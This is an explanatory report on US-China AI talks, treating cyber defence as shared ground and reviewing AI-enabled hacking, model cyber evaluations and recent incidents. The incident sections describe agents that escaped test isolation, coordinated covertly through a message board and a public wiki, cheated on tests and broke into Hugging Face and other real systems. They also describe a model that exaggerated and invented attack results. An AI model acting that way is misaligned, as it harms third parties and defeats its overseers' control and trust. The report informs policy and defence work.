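# Cyber defence as common ground in US-China talks on AI

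## The talks in brief and the terms they use

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. They also agreed to set up the incident channel, a line on which either government could warn the other of a serious incident involving AI. Both governments announced the channel after a three-day summit in Washington, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. China calls the talks the AI Dialogue, while the United States prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

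The talks are an odd arrangement because the two countries compete to build the most capable AI and their intelligence services break into each other's computer networks. By the time President Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). One method Washington complains of is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains abilities its developer did not pay to create. Yet on that visit Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI, which had consisted of only one round, in Geneva in 2024, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments from June 2026.

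Supporters of the talks point out that both countries run hospitals, banks and power grids on software that a third party could attack with the help of AI, so both stand to gain from better defences. The main question is whether this shared interest is real or too weak to survive the spying. A second, factual question is what the incident channel is. When the White House announced it, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The third question is practical and concerns what two governments that distrust each other could usefully discuss.

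Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put the alert proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent's usual counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles China's economic negotiations with Washington. Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity before agreeing to the channel. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was more measured, saying that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

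### How a cyberattack works, and why repairs come late

Most software contains mistakes. A mistake that lets an outsider do things the maker never intended is called a vulnerability. For example, engineers at a regional power company might log in from home through a remote-access program that is designed for short user names but never checks their length. Someone who sends a very long user name can overwrite part of the computer's memory and, with enough care, make the computer run instructions of their choosing.

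An attacker who finds this flaw writes an exploit, a piece of code that triggers it reliably, and then scans the internet for organisations that run the same program. Once on the power company's login server, the attacker looks for stored passwords and uses them to move from machine to machine until reaching something valuable, such as the email archive or the consoles that control the substations. Weeks can pass between entry and any visible harm, which gives defenders who are looking a chance to find the intruder. Many attacks need no software flaw, because an employee who types a password into a fake login page also gives the attacker access.

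Software makers fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, a corrected version of the software. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a "zero-day", because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A well-meaning researcher who finds one will normally tell the maker privately and publish nothing until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maker then writes, tests and releases the patch, and every customer has to install it.

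Most of the delay comes from installation. The power company cannot restart its control computers whenever it likes, so it waits for planned maintenance. Its staff also want to test the patch first, in case it breaks something else. Some of its equipment is so old that the manufacturer no longer issues patches, and some contains the faulty program as a component that nobody at the company knows is there. Meanwhile, the release of the patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the hole.

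In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later an attack called WannaCry spread through computers without the patch, including some in English hospitals. It locked their files, and the attackers demanded payment to unlock them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote at the time that the attackers had used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. By that account, an American agency had known about a flaw in software that Americans used every day and had kept it as a tool for breaking into other people's computers.

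The agency could do that because the same knowledge serves attack and defence. A programmer repairing a flaw and an intruder exploiting it both need to know exactly where it lies. A tool that searches a company's own network for unpatched machines can also search a stranger's. The overlap remains when AI does the work. One contributor to the ChinaFile collection described AI's emerging ability to "independently identify, patch, and exploit software vulnerabilities". This complicates the US-China talks, because if American officials tell Chinese officials about a flaw so that both countries can patch it, they also give Chinese hackers a way into every American system that has yet to install the patch. Chinese officials would take the same risk by telling American officials about a flaw.

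### Espionage, crime, sabotage and pre-positioning

What an intruder does after getting in depends on the purpose of the attack, and governments react very differently to different purposes.

Espionage is the theft of information. A spy in the power company's network copies plans and correspondence and tries to avoid being noticed. International law does not generally ban peacetime spying, and governments tend to protest about it while doing it themselves. Crime is done for money, as when a gang encrypts the company's billing records and demands payment for the key. Sabotage is disruption or damage, such as switching off substations to black out a city.

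Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime and leaving it unused, so that the intruder can disrupt that infrastructure if a conflict comes, for example by causing a blackout. The usual targets are critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and telephone networks.

Espionage and pre-positioning can look almost identical to the victim. In both cases an intruder has quietly got in, stolen passwords and stayed. Investigators have to judge the purpose partly from where the intruder went. A substation controller holds few secrets compared with a ministry's email server, so a foreign state with a hidden account on the controller is probably pre-positioning. That is an inference, and the accused government can always deny it.

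Crime and state action are also hard to tell apart. WannaCry looked like extortion, but in December 2017, seven months after the attack, the White House publicly blamed North Korea. Attribution, which means working out who is responsible for an attack, is slow because attackers route their traffic through hacked computers in other countries and use one another's tools.

Much therefore depends on which attackers the two governments have in mind. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would work out practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models", in a remark that a ChinaFile contributor quoted. The term "nonstate actors" covers criminals and terrorists but not the American and Chinese intelligence services.

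### Frontier models, agents and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced one called Mythos and said that releasing it to the public would be too destabilising for cybersecurity. According to one ChinaFile contributor, members of the Trump administration began to say after the announcement that some regulation might be prudent.

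An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to check a company's website for outdated software would run a scanning program, read the results, look up the known flaws in each component, test whether they apply and write a report. An intruder could give the agent a different instruction and use most of the same steps. Attackers have already used agents to run large parts of real intrusions.

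Many developers keep their AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so the developers can watch for misuse and cut people off. The Trump administration relied on this control in the summer of 2026, when it pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run the model privately and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known publisher of such models.

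In a June 2026 collection, ChinaFile's editors cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index to put US companies narrowly ahead of Chinese ones at the frontier of AI. They added that Chinese firms were making up for lower-quality chips by releasing open-weight models.

Commentators disagree about how much the lead is worth. The same editors judged Chinese firms arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across the Global South. One of their contributors thought the gap in capability was widening, and argued that Chinese laboratories still look to Silicon Valley to define the frontier. Another doubted that a single "AI race" exists, because the term AI covers so many different things. The narrower comparison relevant to cyber defence is who has the models that are best at finding flaws and who may use them. According to a further contributor, Chinese officials sought access to Mythos and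 did not get it.

### Official and unofficial talks

In official talks, also called track one, serving officials speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. The AI Dialogue is a track one talk. In track two talks, scholars, former officials and people from companies speak only for themselves. They can suggest ideas that no serving official could risk raising, and their governments can disown those ideas if things go badly. In track 1.5 talks, serving officials also attend, usually to listen and test ideas without making commitments.

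One long-running track two dialogue is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By spring 2024 the two had been meeting in neutral countries for five years to discuss AI in national security, and two private foundations funded the work. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams kept their work discreet partly so that the two governments could gain the confidence to discuss such sensitive subjects directly.

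Part of that work was a glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the teams went through six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published, without trying to force a common one. Official talks also face the problem of defining terms. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the governments to begin by trying to agree on basic terms "like what defines a frontier AI model", the Washington Examiner reported in July 2026.

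### Why Washington says "super intelligence"

One difference in terms arose before the September summit ended. Earlier that month, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI needed a new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.

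The order renamed AI as SI but kept the existing definition in US law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand meets that definition. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, advised clients that the range of technologies federal law covers stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

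AI developers use "superintelligence", usually one word, in a much narrower sense, to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants Congress to reserve "SI" for models that reach or come close to that bar. Even the executive branch has applied the change inconsistently. Giella found a State Department web page that called an initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down.

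After the summit, the White House said China had also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported, but Chinese documents give no sign of this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text refers to an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the text from China's State Council refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also kept to "artificial intelligence". Beijing may have agreed only that Washington could use the term in its own documents, or the White House may have overstated what Xi had accepted.

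An "SI incident" in an American document could be any incident involving AI, including an ordinary criminal's use of an ordinary model, and not only one involving a machine smarter than people. The definition is too broad to help decide which incidents are serious enough for one government to call the other.

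## What AI has changed in cyberattack and defence

Most publicly recorded AI-related cyber incidents began when a person directed a model to break into something. In a few, all from 2026, nobody gave that instruction. In the best-known case, agents being tested at an American company got out of their test environment and broke into another company's servers. The public knows about these incidents mainly through AI developers, who see only what happens on their own models and also sell security products. Government testers in Britain and the United States provide a partial check by measuring the models' abilities themselves.

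### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group in its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. The purpose was espionage, and the operators had Claude sort the stolen data by intelligence value.

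The group had built software that broke each attack into small tasks and handed them to copies of Claude, so that each request looked like routine technical work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. A person chose the target, and Claude then mapped the network, searched it for flaws and wrote the code to exploit them. A person had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to copy. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work over the whole campaign.

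Some outside experts were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

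Anthropic's own account supports some of this scepticism. The company inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the volume and timing of requests, and the figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often the attacks succeeded. The attackers relied mostly on standard tools that anyone can download. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. The campaign is good evidence that AI had made ordinary hacking much less laborious by autumn 2025, but weak evidence that it had made possible any break-in that a skilled team could not have managed.

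A case from the following spring came closer to that. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it against many organisations at once. The group's mistakes probably hindered the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch. Ordinary coordinated disclosure worked in this case, though partly because the criminals were careless.

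In August 2026, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) highlighted a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and break-ins linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal gang that steals data and demands payment. Anthropic said that humans often oversaw the operations and no longer did the hands-on work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This division of labour had been news in November 2025,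 but ten months later it was common, at least among the attackers Anthropic caught.

Technical skill seems to matter less than it did. Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical ability no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. They now differed in orchestration, the ability to set up models and tools to work through an attack together. The sample leaves out anyone who escaped notice, a group that presumably includes a disproportionate share of the most careful attackers. Still, undergraduates who can produce exploits with a rented model look like the "nonstate actors" that Bessent said in May he wanted to keep away from such systems.

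### Claude Mythos and early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. The company attributed this to general programming ability, reasoning that a model that can understand and rewrite complex software can also find its flaws. If that is right, any laboratory that builds a better programming model will probably also get a better hacking model, even if it did not intend to.

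Anthropic held the model back from general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, all American: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

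Anthropic later added more partners to the group, many of them companies and nonprofits that maintain software other organisations rely on. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The programme now has three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some are short puzzles in which a model must exploit a flaw in a small target to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Other tests use simulated company networks. One, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly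 20 hours to do this.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed one of the simulations, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one developer's models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

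AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can finish without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

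### How close Chinese models have come

One way to measure the gap is to find how much earlier a closed model performed as well as the best open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) did this with 70 short tasks and the institute's simulated networks. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on "The Last Ones". Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also likened GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of a closed model from February 2026.

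AISI acknowledged a weakness in that comparison. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and those two made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The result therefore doesn't show that open-weight models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

Tests of the next Chinese model suggested that they might take longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker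 can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone first gave it a way in. They claimed no more than that because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built a route through it.

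In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Axios reported. On ExploitBench it came behind both. Together with the Kimi K3 results, this suggests that by August Chinese laboratories had roughly caught up at finding flaws but still trailed at turning them into working attacks. Finding flaws is the more useful skill for a defender. Chinese officials had failed to get access to Mythos, but a Chinese company now had a model that was good at finding flaws. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software that American companies also run.

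Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The company acknowledged that once the weights were released, it would have no control over how people altered or used the model. Cost is also unlikely to deter anyone. According to AISI, one long attempted attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in its comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

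### Agents that attacked without instructions

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts open-weight models and training data online. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into its systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software, and had switched off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and searched the internet for answers to the test. This search led them into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data and some passwords.

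OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training also contributed, because an earlier run had rewarded agents for similar forms of cheating.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models, work on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had put the number of attacking agents at one or two.

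Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a combination of security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. The company disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but could not say in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) which model had powered it. One team at OpenAI had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. A security alert on 19 July prompted a wider investigation, and OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July.

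For several days after the announcement, the victim knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. A Chinese company in the same position could easily have suspected the American government, and the attacker would have been even harder to identify if OpenAI had kept quiet.

OpenAI did keep another case quiet for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Its agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Reuters reported that two outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and that they counted more than 15,000 edits. A spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in the report on that incident. The harm to the wiki was minor compared with the Hugging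 Face break-in, but the public learned of the episode only because the two researchers went looking. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites, and it later emerged that one agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

Other organisations' tests have also gone wrong. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems and found that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In August, a US security firm found that Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment's isolation, according to Reuters' *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

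The Hugging Face and AISI incidents happened with safeguards lowered and hacking as the assigned task, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent in ordinary commercial use would attack anyone. But laboratories have to run tests like these to learn what their models can do, and the Kimi K3 case shows that the problem is not confined to American models.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

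AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, and it can help write the patches. It does much less to speed up the installation of patches, which causes most of the delay in repairs, and an attacker needs only one exploit and one unpatched machine.

Organisations were already repairing security flaws too slowly before the 2026 models arrived. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 159 that were first publicly reported as exploited in the first quarter of 2025. For 28% of them, evidence of attacks appeared within a day of the flaw's publication. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fully repair known, exploited flaws in devices that handle outside connections to a company's network, such as firewalls and remote-access systems. Over the year, they fully repaired only about 54% of these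 flaws.

Those figures come from a time when writing an exploit usually took a skilled person's effort, so attackers ignored many flaws that were not worth the trouble. Cheap, capable models make more of those flaws worth exploiting. They also shorten the time between entry and serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July and had administrator-level control of several groups of servers on 12 July. Those two days were a weekend, so a defender who waited until Monday morning to check alerts would have missed both steps.

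AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The gap of four to seven months is long enough for an organisation that patches at the median speed, but only if someone with access to the closed model finds the flaw and gets it fixed. It does not help with flaws that organisations leave unpatched all year. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, less than half the median patching time that Verizon reports.

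Defenders have some advantages. They can run a model over their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and they can do so before the software goes on sale. They also hold the records of what an intruder did. Hugging Face ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving its systems. An American company therefore relied on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. Hugging Face said that this was not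 an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Access programmes for vetted security teams, like Anthropic's, should ease the problem for the teams they admit.

The balance therefore depends heavily on who is defending. A large software maker or bank with early access to the best models, and staff to act on what they find, may well be safer than it was in 2025. A small hospital or water utility probably will not be, at least for some years. It has little say over when its suppliers issue patches, it may have nobody watching for intruders at the weekend, and its network may resemble the weakly defended ones that Kimi K3 can already attack. American officials also say Chinese state hackers have been pre-positioning in utilities, among other places. Better models will make new software safer, but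 these organisations will keep running old software for a long time.

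## The argument that both governments share an interest in defence

The case for treating cyber defence as common ground between Washington and Beijing depends on four premises:

1. Both countries are exposed to attacks run by AI.
2. Some of these attacks come from criminals, other private groups or runaway agents, which neither government controls.
3. Better defence in one country does not cost the other more than it gains.
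4. Talking achieves something that neither government could achieve alone.

The argument needs all four. For example, two countries could both be exposed and still have nothing to discuss if each could solve the problem on its own.

### How exposed each country is

The US government has plenty of evidence that American networks are vulnerable to attack. Iranian hackers are among the latest suspects in AI-assisted attacks on American and British infrastructure, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. On 19 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about hackers' use of AI.

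The best demonstration of China's exposure is a simulated attack on WeChat, the app that people in China use for much of daily life. Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, California, published it in early September. Its researchers had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next on its own. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the worm could easily have compromised millions of accounts if released. Other Chinese platforms may have similar problems. *Before parity*, an April 2026 essay in China Books Review, argues that they are unusually large targets because their designers had to satisfy the state's surveillance demands. A service that lets officials read messages has to keep those messages readable somewhere, and an intruder who breaks in there can read them too.

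Some Americans involved in the talks think Chinese leaders underrate the danger. At a meeting, American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. A person familiar with the talks told Nikkei that the leadership "appears overly confident that their internet firewall protects them", according to TNW's early September article *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

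The technical half of that warning is sound. The firewall works at the border, so it does little to stop an attacker who already controls a computer in Shanghai or runs an open-weight model there. A worm in WeChat would spread between Chinese accounts without crossing the border. TNW adds that the firewall does nothing against a swarm of agents, but this goes a bit too far, because a government that can cut off foreign traffic could at least stop an agent that depends on a model hosted abroad.

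The half about what Chinese leaders believe is harder to accept, because it rests on one unnamed person and Chinese officials have said much that suggests otherwise. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote in a mid-September essay that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which posed "serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the essay named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. By June, Chinese security companies and leading state universities had begun building their own AI agents to defend against such attacks, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven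 Cyber Threats* (2026). None of this proves that Chinese defences are good, but it suggests that the government does not expect a filter to protect it.

Chinese officials also talk about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Xi told Communist Party leaders at a study session that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks" shortly before the September talks. The day after Chen's essay, the regulator issued a new version of its AI safety framework, which focuses on agents and robots and lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework also warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating" trend, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese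 AI goes rogue?*. The framework is guidance and has no legal force.

Beijing's worries only partly match Washington's. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen put the threat to political and ideological security first, meaning AI-made rumours and hostile propaganda, and did not mention human extinction. American negotiators could hardly help China counter that threat without helping it censor. Attacks on infrastructure are easier to discuss because both governments mean roughly the same thing by the term.

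A hospital in Chengdu is exposed to any AI model that an attacker anywhere can use, including an American one. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American developers debate, but the hospital's exposure does not depend on how advanced China's own models are.

The two governments are still preparing mostly for harm they expect rather than harm that has already happened. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of new flaws then reached record levels, but by mid-September nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks, Martin noted.

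### Attackers that neither government controls

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has examined misuse by non-state actors in some detail. Members of both delegations contributed essays to *AI risks from non-state actors*. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan argues that a few hundred dollars now buys access to models that program better than all but the best humans. A small group could run hundreds or thousands of agents in parallel, each looking for a way into a target such as a bank or a power company, and so have skills that once required a large organisation.

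An attacker may not even need a credit card. According to Scientific American, one research team built a prototype AI worm with an open-weight model inside an isolated virtual network. Because the model was open-weight, no company could have cut off the team's access to it.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, compares the problem to keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments did that by controlling scarce materials, making each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. That kind of agreement carries over to AI, but material controls do not and state responsibility does only partly, because models and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses that governments do not closely watch.

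Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection, questions how cleanly anyone can separate state from non-state activity. The same models, data and people move between companies, universities and governments. Martin reported, for example, that the group of Chinese undergraduates Anthropic caught misusing Claude had found several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Flaws like those could end up with the product's maker, a criminal buyer or an intelligence service, so knowing that students found them does not show whether a state will benefit.

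Runaway agents are a better example of a threat with no hostile government behind it. Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) observed that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer helped carry it out. Agents also cross borders. News of the OpenAI breach in Australia broke on the second day of Xi's September visit to Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026).

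The phrase "neither government controls" needs some qualification. Washington has legal power over OpenAI and Beijing has it over Moonshot AI, so each government could act against its own companies' agents but not the other's. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the people able to switch it off would be in the United States.

The premise requires only that some attacks come from such sources. The public record establishes this, but not what share of attacks they account for. If most serious attacks on American infrastructure came from the Chinese state, the common ground would still exist, but it would be much smaller than its advocates suggest.

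### What one side's defence costs the other

If an American power company patches a software flaw that Chinese spies were using, China loses a way in but also benefits, because Chinese organisations that run the same software can install the same patch. *Before parity*, which is otherwise wary of Beijing, accepts that China will benefit as the makers of global software platforms repair them.

Each country also has an interest in the other's factories and banks continuing to work. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, endorse an argument by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would have worldwide effects comparable to those of the COVID pandemic. Worms are especially hard to confine. Russia launched the NotPetya worm against Ukraine in 2017, and it reached at least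 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia (Fei 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*). GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage and that WannaCry, another worm, caused $1 billion.

The argument for a shared interest in defence applies to patches, but much less to the models that find the flaws, since a Chinese bank could use Mythos to find flaws in an American bank's code as well as its own. American officials therefore have good reason to welcome repairs to Chinese networks while still refusing Beijing the tool that would speed them up.

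*Before parity* proposes a compromise in which Anthropic's engineers would test the code of an agreed list of important Chinese firms, with a cap on use of the model. The firms would learn about flaws in their code without getting the model. The essay doesn't discuss the fact that they would have to show their source code to an American company, which Chinese security officials would surely dislike.

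### Whether China has to catch up first

The same essay, published shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, makes the best-known case for waiting. It compares China to the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age and argues that no credible conversation about governing and controlling AI is possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. In this view, China's priority is to close the gap, and the further behind it thinks it is, the more reason it has to steal or sabotage. The essay still recommends agreeing on a few stabilising principles now and making deeper cooperation depend on how China behaves in cyberspace.

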